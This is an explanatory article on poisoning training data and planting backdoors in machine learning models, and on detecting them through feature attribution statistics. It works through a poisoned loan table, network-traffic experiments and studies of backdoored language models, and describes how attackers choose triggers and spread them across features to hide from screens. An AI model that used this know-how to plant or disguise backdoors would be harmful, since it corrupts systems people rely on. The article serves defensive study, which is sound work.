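# Detecting poisoned training data and backdoors from feature importance statistics

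## Poisoning, backdoors and feature attributions

Data poisoning is tampering with training examples to change the behaviour of the model trained on them. An ordinary supervised model learns from a table of past cases. Each row is one example, and each column is a feature (income, age, the length of a network connection), except for the label column, which holds the answer the model should learn to give. Anyone who can add or alter rows has some influence over the rule the model learns. One possible result is a backdoor, a learned rule that gives the attacker's chosen output when a trigger (a particular feature value, pattern or phrase) is present and otherwise leaves the model's behaviour normal.

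A backdoored model depends on something it should ignore. Feature attributions measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction, so an analyst might notice the tampering by examining them. How well this works depends heavily on what the analyst can compare them with.

According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the first known poisoning attack was in 2006 and targeted a program that generated signatures for computer worms. In later real incidents, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to the VirusTotal threat intelligence service so that it would misclassify the family.

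### A poisoned loan table

Suppose a lender trains a model on past loans to predict whether an applicant will repay. Its inputs are income, existing debt, years in the current job, and a referral code that records how the applicant found the lender. An employee at one branch enters a few dozen invented records of people with low incomes and heavy debts, all with referral code 417 and all marked "repaid". The code predicts those labels and income and debt don't, so the model learns to give the code a large weight. Months later, an applicant with no means of repaying writes 417 on the form, and the model approves the loan. Applicants with other codes get much the same decisions as they would have without the invented records, so the lender's accuracy tests on ordinary applications don't reveal the problem.

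Let $f$ be the model, $T$ the operation that writes the trigger into an input, and $y_t$ the attacker's target label. *CatBack* (2025), a study of backdoors in tables with both numbers and categories, defines a backdoor as requiring $f(T(x)) = y_t$ for every input $x$, while predictions on clean inputs stay nearly the same. The poisoning rate is $m/n$, where $m$ is the number of poisoned rows and $n$ the number of clean ones.

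The poisoned share of the training data can be very small. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added about 50 images to a face recognition training set of around 600,000 and got the target label on more than 90% of triggered inputs. For tables, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, tested three transformer-based neural networks on several datasets, including one of loans. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label, and clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on untampered test data. Changing a single feature value was enough for a success rate near 100% in almost all cases, with hardly any loss of clean accuracy compared with an unpoisoned model. The attack also worked on XGBoost, a widely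 used method that combines many decision trees.

The attacker has to choose the trigger values carefully. Pleiter and colleagues first used values 10% beyond a column's normal range, which a model learns easily but anyone inspecting the data can spot as outliers. They then used the most common value in each of three important columns. Each value was ordinary, but the combination was rare, and they checked that no clean row contained it. This trigger required poisoning more of the data, up to 3%. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), an insurance case study, also calls for realistic values. It notes that because the trigger has to consist of feature values the table already allows, the border between a backdoor and poisoning without a trigger is not completely clear.

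An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoning the training data, by altering the training code or editing the finished model's parameters. A search of the original training table won't find these backdoors because the table is clean. Tabular foundation models use labelled rows as context when making predictions, so an attacker can target them without interfering with training. The attack in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) plants the link between trigger and label in those context rows.

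### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can change

Some poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes a model worse in general. In an early example NIST gives, researchers filled spam messages with words common in legitimate email, so the trained filter began to block legitimate email too. This damage usually shows up in standard performance measures. A backdoor barely changes those measures, so a defender needs another signal to detect it. Targeted poisoning falls between the two, since it changes the prediction for a few chosen inputs and requires no trigger.

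*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) classifies attacks by the access they require. Poisoning that lowers accuracy or causes a chosen input to be misclassified requires access only to the training data. A backdoor attacker must alter both the training data and the input that will carry the trigger, so the defender has a second chance to detect the attack.

Attacks also differ in what happens to the labels. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes labels and leaves the features alone. The invented loan records combine a trigger with a false label, which Pleiter and colleagues call a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct and the attacker alters only the features. For example, the branch employee could take real customers who repaid and change their referral code to 417. An audit would find every label correct, yet the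 code would still correlate with repayment. NIST considers clean-label attacks the more realistic threat when someone else does the labelling, as with malware, where an attacker can submit files but antivirus software labels them.

Clean-label attacks are somewhat less efficient than dirty-label ones. The customer's income and debt already explain the repayment, so the model relies less on the code. On a table of forest cover types, Pleiter and colleagues needed 37 poisoned rows for a successful dirty-label attack on one network, and 121 to get comparable results with clean labels. That is still a tiny fraction of the table's 581,000 rows, and a person checking the labels by hand would find no false ones.

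### Attributions for a single prediction

An attribution is a number for how much one feature contributed to one prediction. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, compare several ways to compute it. One of the simplest is gradient times input:

$$R_j(x) = x_j \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

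The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as feature $j$ changes. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model of total capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which makes the second investment look far more important. But if someone put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, the amounts each investment contributes to the total.

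Neural networks built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, behave like a linear model near almost any input. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, use this property to screen a network that classifies internet traffic from 121 features. For each record, they calculate every feature's contribution by multiplying its value by the slope of the output score with respect to that feature. They then look for records with abnormal contributions.

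Gradient times input uses zero as its built-in reference point, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) makes explicit. Zero is a sensible reference for a dark pixel or an absent word, but an odd one for a borrower's age.

SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, use an average as the reference instead. They rest on the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payout is the gap between this prediction and the model's average output. For $M$ features the SHAP value of feature $j$ is

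$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{M}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all features, $S$ runs over every subset that leaves out $j$, and $v(S)$ is the output one would expect knowing only the features in $S$. The fractions are easier to follow as an average over orderings. Reveal the features one at a time, note how much the expected output moves when feature $j$ appears, and average over all possible orders. With three features, $j$ comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third. In the rest it comes second, after each of the other two equally often, so the weights are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

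The quantity $v(S)$ requires a way to "not know" a feature. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, set out the usual method. Keep the features in $S$ at their actual values, fill in the others from each of $K$ rows of a background dataset, and average the model's outputs:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x^{k}_{\bar S},\, x_S)$$

Here $x_S$ holds the known values and $x^k_{\bar S}$ holds the values taken from background row $k$. The background is often a sample of the training data, so it may include poisoned rows if that data is poisoned. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice programs sample subsets or exploit the model's structure.

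For a linear model the whole sum collapses. Let $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, with independent features, and write $\bar{x}_j$ for the background mean of feature $j$. Then

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i x_i + \sum_{i \notin S} w_i \bar{x}_i$$

Adding feature $j$ to $S$ replaces $w_j\bar{x}_j$ with $w_j x_j$ and changes nothing else, so $v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S) = w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$ whatever $S$ contains. The weights in the Shapley formula sum to one, and therefore

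$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value in this input and its average. The baseline, $b + \sum_j w_j\bar{x}_j$, is the model's average output. (Lundberg and Lee print the baseline as $b$ alone, which is right only when the weighted means sum to zero.) Independence matters because $v(S)$ is meant to be the expected output given the known features. When features are correlated, knowing one changes what to expect of the others. Filling in the unknown features from background rows ignores this, and Aas and colleagues warn that the resulting explanations can be very wrong, even for a linear model.

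Now suppose the loan model is linear and has a feature that equals 1 if the referral code is 417 and 0 otherwise. The feature's weight is 4, and 1% of background rows have the code. An applicant who writes 417 gets a SHAP value of $4 \times (1 - 0.01) = 3.96$ for that feature, and everyone else gets $4 \times (0 - 0.01) = -0.04$. Gradient times input gives 4 and 0. The two methods nearly agree here because the feature's background average is close to zero. For age or income, they could differ a great deal.

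### Summaries over many predictions

Each of these numbers describes one prediction. An importance statistic, such as a mean, a high quantile or a difference between groups, summarizes attributions over many predictions. Høyheim and colleagues, for instance, cluster records with similar contributions and compare each feature's mean contribution across clusters.

The choice of summary statistic affects whether feature attributions reveal a trigger. In a linear model, each feature's SHAP values average exactly zero over the background dataset because deviations from a mean cancel out, so analysts usually average absolute values instead. Even the mean absolute value can hide a trigger that occurs in few rows. Pleiter and colleagues used the importance scores built into standard classifiers and found that their attacks left the feature ranking mostly unchanged. In many of those attacks, the trigger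 feature was already important before poisoning, so its high rank was not evidence of a backdoor.

### Four things to screen

Pleiter and colleagues describe two ways a victim can end up with a backdoored model. The victim may train on data from a source that the attacker partly controls, or may outsource the training and receive a finished model. The victim can still examine the poisoned rows in the first case, but in the second the attacker has every reason to withhold them.

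A screener may have to decide whether anyone has tampered with a dataset. The screener has all the rows and labels and can train models on them, but also needs to know something about the clean distribution, the one the data would have without tampering. This knowledge can come from reference data, a set of examples trusted to follow the clean distribution. With enough reference data, the screener can train a clean control model in the same way as the suspect model and compare the two models' attributions.

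Judging single training examples requires the same materials but a more detailed answer. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library of attacks and defences, has a standard interface for this task that takes a model and its training data and returns a set of suspect rows. The owner can delete those rows and retrain, but Høyheim and colleagues point out that this risks losing valuable data.

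A screener may receive a finished model without its training data, and have only the model and perhaps a modest clean sample collected independently. The screener can compute gradient times input with access to the parameters, or SHAP values from predictions alone. But an attribution always belongs to a particular input, so if no application in the sample has code 417, the value of 3.96 never appears. The method of Høyheim and colleagues therefore requires data in which the trigger is sufficiently present, although it need not be the training data. In their experiments, having the trigger in 1% of samples was enough.

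The last case is screening an input at run time. The screener has the model, the new input and usually some clean examples for comparison, but not the correct label, and has to decide before anyone acts on the prediction. If the attacker is using the backdoor, the trigger is in that input. Høyheim and colleagues suggest that their method could serve here as a filter that blocks suspicious inputs, or as an alarm.

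### False alarms and missed detections

In each of these tasks, the screener reduces the evidence to a score, such as the largest attribution in a row, and flags whatever scores above a chosen threshold. Each decision has four possible outcomes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Tampered with** | Correct detection | Missed detection |
| **Clean** | False alarm | Correct pass |

The false alarm rate is the share of clean items that the screener flags. The missed detection rate is the share of tampered items that the screener fails to flag. Suppose a table has 10,000 rows, of which 100 are poisoned, and the screener flags 80 of the poisoned rows and 99 of the clean ones. The missed detection rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%, and the false alarm rate is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. More than half of the flagged rows are nevertheless clean.

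What counts as an item depends on the task. When the task is to check finished models, the false alarm rate is the share of clean models flagged. Estimating it requires testing many clean models, because many predictions from one model still cover only one item.

Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed detections. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate (one minus the missed detection rate) against the false alarm rate. When the scores of clean and tampered items overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors. Pleiter and colleagues encountered this problem with a defence that scores training rows by a network's internal activations. When the attacker chose trigger values typical of the target class, rows from a different class produced a similar pattern of scores, and a defender could easily have mistaken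 them for poison.

Estimating the two rates also requires different evidence. A screener with good reference data can set the threshold so that, say, 1% of clean examples exceed it, without having seen an attack. To estimate the rate of missed detections, the screener needs examples known to be poisoned, and usually has to plant them.

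## How a trigger shows up in importance statistics

Whether a trigger stands out in an importance statistic depends on how often it occurs, how strongly it moves the output, and how the analyst summarizes the attributions. Suppose, for example, that a linear loan model has 20 independent ordinary features, each with weight 1 and values from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). It also has a binary trigger feature with weight 8, which equals 1 in poisoned rows and 0 in the rest. The model approves an application when the total score is above zero.

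The large weight makes the backdoor reliable. The ordinary features add up to a score with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and half of all applications pass without the trigger. The trigger adds 8 to the score, which raises the share that pass to about 96%. A weight of 3 would stand out much less among the other features, but then only about 75% of triggered applications would pass. A reliable backdoor therefore needs a trigger with a large effect on the output, and attributions measure that effect.

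### A rare feature with a large effect

Let 1% of rows contain the trigger. The SHAP formula for linear models then gives the trigger feature $8 \times (1 - 0.01) = 7.92$ in a triggered row and $8 \times (0 - 0.01) = -0.08$ in every other row. The mean absolute attribution is

$$0.01 \times 7.92 + 0.99 \times 0.08 \approx 0.158$$

The mean absolute attribution of an ordinary feature is the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable, $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. The trigger therefore ranks last of the 21 features by this measure, even though its effect on a triggered row is about ten times the typical effect of an ordinary feature.

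In general, a binary feature with weight $w$ that occurs in a share $p$ of rows has a mean absolute attribution of $2wp(1-p)$. Because this value depends on both weight and frequency, the analyst can't recover either from it alone. A harmless feature with weight 0.32 that occurs in half the rows would also score about 0.158.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, describe the same problem in medicine. They trained a model to predict the risk of death from records of 14,407 people and plotted each person's SHAP values as separate dots. Many medical tests had low average importance but mattered a great deal for a few people with extreme results, which a bar chart of averages would not have shown.

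### More clean data, the same trigger

If the dataset grows from 25,000 rows to 2.5 million while the number of poisoned rows stays at 250, the poisoned share falls from the earlier 1% to 0.01%. The trigger's mean absolute attribution falls by a factor of about 100, to about 0.0016, but its attribution in a triggered row rises only from 7.92 to 7.9992.

This assumes that the model still learns a weight of 8 from the larger dataset. For a linear model that is plausible, because every clean row has a 0 in the trigger column and so provides no evidence about what the column's weight should be. Suppose the lender fits the model by least squares with a penalty $c\,w^2$ on large weights. With $m$ poisoned rows, whose labels differ on average by $r$ from what the other features predict, the trigger's weight comes out at approximately

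$$w = \frac{m}{m + c}\, r$$

The size of the dataset doesn't appear unless the lender increases the penalty in proportion to the number of rows, in which case the extra clean data would weaken the backdoor.

Large language models are far from linear, so whether the same holds for them has to be tested by experiment. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens (words or fragments of words). The aim was to make the models write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

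In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one, because the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They measured the models' outputs and did not compute attributions. But if a trigger has a similar effect on a prompt in both models, and its share of the training text is about 20 times smaller in the larger one, any average of its influence over that text will also be about 20 times smaller.

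They found much the same when they fine-tuned existing models, that is, trained them further on a smaller dataset. In one test they taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time. They fitted a curve to these results, in which the number required grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. On that curve, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number required by only about five, whatever success rate the attacker wants. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the number required clearly depends only weakly on dataset size.

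Although the required number of poisoned examples is near-constant, it is not always 250. In the German test, it rose from 20 to 90 when the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model's parameters, was lowered. The order of the data also mattered. When the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, a long run of clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. The behaviours tested were simple, and more complex ones may take more data. For a screener, the poisoned share of a dataset is therefore a poor guide to whether a backdoor exists, and so is any importance statistic that shrinks along with that share.

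### The blind spot on clean inputs

An analyst who has only a finished model and a clean sample has no triggered rows to examine. For the linear model, the trigger column is zero in every row of that sample, so its SHAP value and its gradient times input are zero too. The gradient is still 8, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. An analyst who looked at the gradients or read the weights would notice that the model depends strongly on a column that never varies in the sample.

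A nonlinear model can lack even this clue. Replace the trigger's linear term with

$$g(x) = 8 \max(0,\, x - 4)$$

where clean values of $x$ run from 0 to 3 and the attacker's trigger is $x = 5$. For any clean value, $x - 4$ is negative, so the unit's output is zero and its slope is zero. At $x = 5$ the output is 8 and the slope is 8. The SHAP value, measured against a clean background, is also 8. (Gradient times input gives $5 \times 8 = 40$, because it leaves out the constant $-32$ in $8x - 32$.)

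As long as $x$ stays between 0 and 3, this model has the same outputs and gradients as a model without the unit. Any attribution method that uses only outputs and gradients in that range therefore gives the same result for both models. More clean rows or a better summary statistic won't help. The analyst needs data that contains the trigger, a way to inspect the unit's parameters, or a method that searches outside the usual range for inputs that change the prediction.

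The SHAP values are exactly zero only if the background is clean. If 1% of background rows contain the trigger, the unit's average output is 0.08 and every clean row gets an attribution of $-0.08$, as in the linear model. Even an analyst who used poisoned data as the background would therefore see only a very faint trace.

A trigger made of several ordinary values can leave a stronger trace. Suppose two binary features, $a$ and $b$, each equal 1 in 10% of clean rows but never in the same row, and the attacker's unit is $16 \max(0,\, a + b - 1.5)$. It outputs 8 when both features equal 1 and zero otherwise, so its output and gradients are zero on all clean rows. But to compute a SHAP value, the program fills in unknown features from other rows, which can produce the combination missing from clean data. For a clean row with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, when only $a$ is known, the program fills in $b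 = 1$ a tenth of the time, so the expected output is 0.8. Averaging over the two feature orders gives attributions of $+0.4$ for $a$ and $-0.4$ for $b$, even though the unit contributes nothing to the prediction.

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, treat this filling-in as a defect. They prove that whenever groups of features depend on one another, the method evaluates the model on mixtures that don't follow the real distribution of files, and they object that the resulting attributions describe regions where the model never learned anything. This is a serious problem for explaining a malware verdict, but some accidental testing of unusual combinations may help a screener looking for hidden behaviour. The method can only combine values that already occur in the sample, so it can't produce $x = 5$ from values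 between 0 and 3.

### Comparing the statistics

The table gives the summary statistics for the linear trigger in both datasets and for the nonlinear unit when the analyst has only clean rows and a clean background. The percentile and the maximum refer to absolute attributions.

| Statistic | Ordinary feature | Trigger, 250 of 25,000 rows | Trigger, 250 of 2.5 million rows | Nonlinear unit, clean rows only |
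|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0.0016 | 0 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.63 | 0.0064 | 0 |
| 99.5th percentile | 2.8 | 7.92 | 0.0008 | 0 |
| Maximum | about 4.1 in the smaller dataset, 5.1 in the larger | 7.92 | 8.00 | 0 |
| Mean in triggered rows minus mean in other rows | about 0 | 8 | 8 | no triggered rows |

Variance gives more weight to large values than the mean does, and by this measure the trigger looks nearly as important as an ordinary feature in the smaller dataset. But the variance is $w^2 p(1-p)$, so it also falls in proportion to $p$, the trigger's share of the rows.

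A high percentile reveals a trigger only if enough rows contain it. The 99.5th percentile, for example, does not reflect the top 0.5% of rows. When 1% of rows contain the trigger, this percentile falls among them and equals 7.92, but when fewer than 0.5% do, it drops to the tiny value that untriggered rows have. An analyst who relies on a percentile is therefore guessing the poisoning rate, which the attacker controls.

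The maximum doesn't depend on the rate, as long as the analyst computes attributions for at least one triggered row. According to the documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, the software orders features by mean absolute value by default, which favours broad effects over rare, large ones. Users can instead sort by maximum absolute value, which in the example moves the trigger from last place to first.

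A sample of rows can also easily miss the maximum. Computing SHAP values can be slow, so analysts may explain only some of the rows. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that general-purpose methods would need almost two days of processor time for the 10,745 rows in their kidney disease data, and they introduced a much faster exact method for tree models. If an analyst explains 1,000 randomly chosen rows out of 2.5 million, the chance of including any of the 250 triggered rows is less than 10%. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 rows. If 1% of the rows were poisoned, about 300 would be enough.

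Ordinary features can also cause false alarms if they have long tails. Those in the example are normally distributed, and their attributions rarely exceed 5, but incomes and loan amounts usually have a few very large values. Suppose one ordinary feature keeps its weight of 1 but follows a standard lognormal distribution (its logarithm is standard normal), rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In 25,000 clean rows, its largest attribution will typically be over 20, and about 40 rows will exceed the trigger's 7.92. An analyst looking only at the largest attributions would investigate this feature first. The long tails in the mortality data suggest that such features are common.

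A trigger has an unusual combination of a large maximum and a small mean absolute value, but dividing the first by the second doesn't help to identify it. For a binary feature that occurs in a fraction $p < 1/2$ of rows, the weight cancels out and the ratio is $1/(2p)$. A ratio of 50 therefore means only that the feature occurs in 1% of rows, which the analyst could find by counting.

Comparing groups of rows avoids the dilution if the analyst can find the right groups. For a linear model, the difference in the trigger's mean attribution between groups A and B is $w(p_A - p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of triggered rows in each. Comparing triggered rows with all the others gives the full 8, but an analyst who could already separate them would not need the comparison. The clustering method of Høyheim and colleagues is one way to look for the groups automatically. An analyst might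 also group rows by information that came with the data. Suppose the 250 poisoned loan records all came from a branch that supplied 5,000 of the 2.5 million rows. The trigger occurs in 5% of that branch's rows and nowhere else, so the difference in means is 0.4. For an ordinary feature with the same distribution in every branch, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.014. The trigger is therefore easy to see in this comparison, although its mean absolute attribution over the whole table is 0.0016.

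A badly chosen grouping causes dilution again. If the analyst splits the 2.5 million rows into two equal groups by label and all the triggered rows fall into one, the difference between the groups is only 0.0016.

Comparing feature contributions across time periods can also expose a change that the overall error hides. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model to predict the length of hospital procedures and simulated three years of use, swapping the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap. When they used SHAP values to divide the error among the features, the contribution of one room's feature shifted clearly at the point of the swap. However, the swap simulated a data-entry fault in the inputs, with no attacker trying to hide it, and the method requires the true outcomes.

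### Triggers spread over several features

An attacker can keep the total effect at 8 but divide it among more columns. For example, the trigger could be eight binary features, each with weight 1, that all equal 1 in the poisoned rows and 0 elsewhere. The backdoor works as well as before, but in a triggered row each of the eight features gets an attribution of only 0.99, which an ordinary feature exceeds in about a third of all rows. As a result, no single feature has a suspicious maximum or percentile.

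SHAP values add up, so the eight attributions still sum to 7.92. But the analyst doesn't know which eight to add, and there are about 3.1 million ways to choose eight columns out of 28. Sums of ordinary features also vary more than single ones do, so a fixed set of eight ordinary features will total 7.92 or more, in either direction, in roughly 130 of 25,000 rows. The same eight attributions rising together, by the same amount, in 250 rows is a better clue. Clustering rows by their attributions might reveal this pattern when rankings of single features don't. In their network-traffic experiment, Høyheim and colleagues found smaller differences in contribution with a two-feature trigger than with a one-feature trigger, though they note that this result came from a single synthetic dataset.

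Features also share the credit when the model responds only to a combination of them. In the earlier example with $a$ and $b$, a row with both values gets 4 for each feature. Lundberg and colleagues regard equal shares as correct for a rule that requires several conditions. They criticize an older method for tree models because it gives less credit to conditions near the top of a tree than to lower ones. Equal credit is fairer as an explanation, but it gives a screener no single large value to find.

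Correlated features can divide the signal even when the attacker uses only one column. Unlike the usual background method, conditional SHAP fills in unknown features with values that are likely given the known ones, as Aas and colleagues recommend for dependent features. Suppose the loan table also records a campaign number, a web page and a form version, each of which identifies referral code 417 exactly, but the model uses only the code. Under conditional SHAP, whichever of the four columns is revealed first accounts for the trigger's whole effect, and the other three add nothing. Each column comes first in a quarter of the possible orders, so each gets $7.92 / 4 = 1.98$. An ordinary feature exceeds that value in about one row in twenty. Mohseni and colleagues prove more generally that if $m$ features carry the same information, conditional SHAP gives each of them $1/m$ of the credit.

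A partial correlation creates a different problem. Mohseni and colleagues also prove that a feature the model never uses receives credit if it helps predict one the model does use. Suppose half of the applications from a particular campaign have code 417. For a clean applicant from that campaign, conditional SHAP assigns $+1.96$ to the campaign and $-2.04$ to the code, and the two nearly cancel. The analyst sees a large attribution on a column the model ignores, in a row with no trigger. The background method avoids this error because it gives an unused column exactly zero.

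The choice of background method does not fully solve the problem of duplicated columns, because the model itself may split its reliance among them. For example, a penalty on squared weights favours four weights of 2 over a single weight of 8. Each column then actually contributes about 2, and no attribution method can restore the original 8 to one of them.

Mohseni and colleagues tested duplication on EMBER-2018, a dataset of features from Windows program files. They added exact copies of existing features and compared the SHAP values before and after. With one copy per feature, the originals lost 49.5% of their attribution in a model built with LightGBM, a tree-based method like XGBoost, which is close to the predicted half. The results with XGBoost were erratic, with some groups of features losing more than 80% and others gaining. The experiment contained no backdoor, and it doesn't isolate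 the attribution formula as cleanly as the paper claims. Mohseni and colleagues attribute the erratic results to how XGBoost chooses between identical columns when it builds its trees, which implies that the model's own use of each column changed. The result is useful for screening whether the formula or the model caused the shift, because attribution moved away from the original columns while accuracy stayed the same.

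### Poisoning without a fixed trigger

Some attackers don't want a backdoor, so they don't need a shared trigger. Suppose such an attacker flips the labels of a random 1% of rows, and the lender codes the two labels as $+1$ and $-1$ and fits a linear model by least squares. On average, the flips multiply every weight by $1 - 2 \times 0.01 = 0.98$, so the mean, percentiles and maximum of each feature's absolute attribution also fall by 2%. The features keep the same ranking, and no row has an unusual attribution. The analyst could detect the change only by knowing the correct values to within 2%, and two models trained on different clean samples may well differ by that much.

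An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more damage than one who flips them at random. But if the altered rows have no feature in common, the model can't learn a single rule from them, and the effect may be small changes in many weights.

*Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers added false data to the training of a model that predicts strategies from the positions of several agents on a grid. As the share of false data grew, the average SHAP values over 100 test samples moved further from those of a model trained on clean data. At 40% false data, the model's performance had fallen to 63%. This is only weak evidence that attributions can reveal diffuse poisoning, because an ordinary performance test would also expose the problem at such high rates, and the researchers had a clean model for comparison.

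## Finding poisoned training examples by their attributions

A screener who has both the model and its training data can compute attributions for every row, including the poisoned rows that contain the trigger. This avoids the blind spot on clean inputs, but the screener doesn't know which rows are poisoned.

Searching for odd-looking rows without using the model can fail completely. In the *CatBack* experiments, isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, flagged as many rows as the attack had poisoned (520 in one table and 9,296 in another), and every flagged row was clean. Poisoned rows may look ordinary but still have an unusual effect on the model, so a screener can group rows by their attributions instead of their raw values.

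### Exact contributions in a ReLU network

Høyheim and colleagues do this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). For any one record, the units that output zero have no effect, and the rest of the network reduces to a linear formula that gives each feature's exact contribution.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units $A = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$ and $B = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$, and an output score of $1.5A + 4B$. For a record with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, unit $A$ outputs 3 and unit $B$ outputs 0. The score around this record is therefore $3x_1 - 1.5x_2$, and the inputs contribute 6 and $-1.5$, which add up to the score of 4.5. For a record with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, only $B$ is active, so the score is $-4x_1 + 4x_2$ and the inputs contribute $-4$ and 12.

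These contributions equal gradient times input. If the units also have constants, the score includes a further term that belongs to no feature. Høyheim and colleagues use the term "active path" for a chain of weights that connects a feature to the output through active units. They expect a trigger to produce unusually strong active paths that are much the same in every triggered record.

Unlike SHAP values, these contributions require no background dataset or averaging over subsets of features. But the method works only with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU.

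### From contributions to a suspicious cluster

The next step is to group records whose contributions are similar. With 121 features, distances between records are hard to use directly, so Høyheim and colleagues first reduce the number of dimensions with kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA). This technique finds the main directions of variation under a chosen measure of similarity. They chose the cosine, which for two lists of contributions $u$ and $v$ is

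$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

It is close to 1 when the features contribute in the same proportions, whatever the overall size of the contributions.

The linear loan model from earlier shows why this separates triggered rows. Its 20 ordinary features each have contributions with standard deviation 1, and its trigger contributes 8. For two triggered rows, the trigger adds 64 to the product in the numerator, while the ordinary features roughly cancel out. Each row's squared length is about $64 + 20 = 84$, so the similarity is about $64/84 = 0.76$. For two untriggered rows, the similarity averages zero with a standard deviation of about 0.22. If the attacker splits the trigger across eight columns that contribute 1 each, the similarity of two triggered rows falls to about $8/28 = 0.29$, which unrelated rows quite often reach by chance.

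They then apply HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups of points separated by sparser regions. The user doesn't have to choose the number of clusters, and the algorithm leaves isolated points unassigned as outliers. For each cluster $c$ and feature $j$, the program computes

$$d_{cj} = (\bar\phi_{cj} - \bar\phi_{Lj})^2$$

where $\bar\phi_{cj}$ is the feature's mean contribution in that cluster and $L$ is the largest cluster. It lists the features with the biggest differences first.

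The method treats the largest cluster as normal behaviour, so it needs no trusted clean data. This is reasonable as long as most rows are clean. But the comparison skips outliers, so the analyst never sees poisoned rows that are too few or too scattered to form a cluster. A screener would have to set the minimum cluster size with this in mind, especially for a large dataset, where a few hundred poisoned rows may be enough for a backdoor.

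Finally, an analyst inspects the records in the suspicious cluster for repeated values or constant offsets in the listed features. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or correlated features, so the analyst needs enough domain knowledge to tell them apart.

### Two planted triggers in network traffic

Høyheim and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of simulated attacks on a small company's network. The dataset has about 1.9 million records, each summarizing the packets in one network flow, and about 3% are malicious. They trained a neural network with three hidden layers and around 10,500 weights to separate malicious from benign traffic.

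The trigger used a packet's time-to-live, a number that limits how many routers the packet can pass through. Senders can easily change this number, so an intruder could realistically produce the trigger. The dataset stores the maximum and minimum time-to-live in each flow, and the maximum is normally between 62 and 64. In the first experiment, the researchers set the maximum to 66 in 1% of the data, split equally between benign and malicious traffic, and relabelled the altered malicious records as benign. In the second, they also set the minimum to 61.

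They clustered only the records the model classified as benign, because that was the attacker's target label. Both experiments produced two main clusters, which differed most in the trigger features. The table combines the researchers' counts with the model's accuracy on malicious traffic before and after they removed the backdoor.

| | One trigger feature | Two trigger features |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered records in the two clusters | 3,236 | 3,573 |
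| Triggered records that fell in the main cluster | 3 (0.1%) | 430 (12%) |
| Accuracy on malicious traffic without the trigger, before removal | 91.34% | 90.91% |
| Accuracy on malicious traffic with the trigger, before removal | 5.19% | 0.00% |
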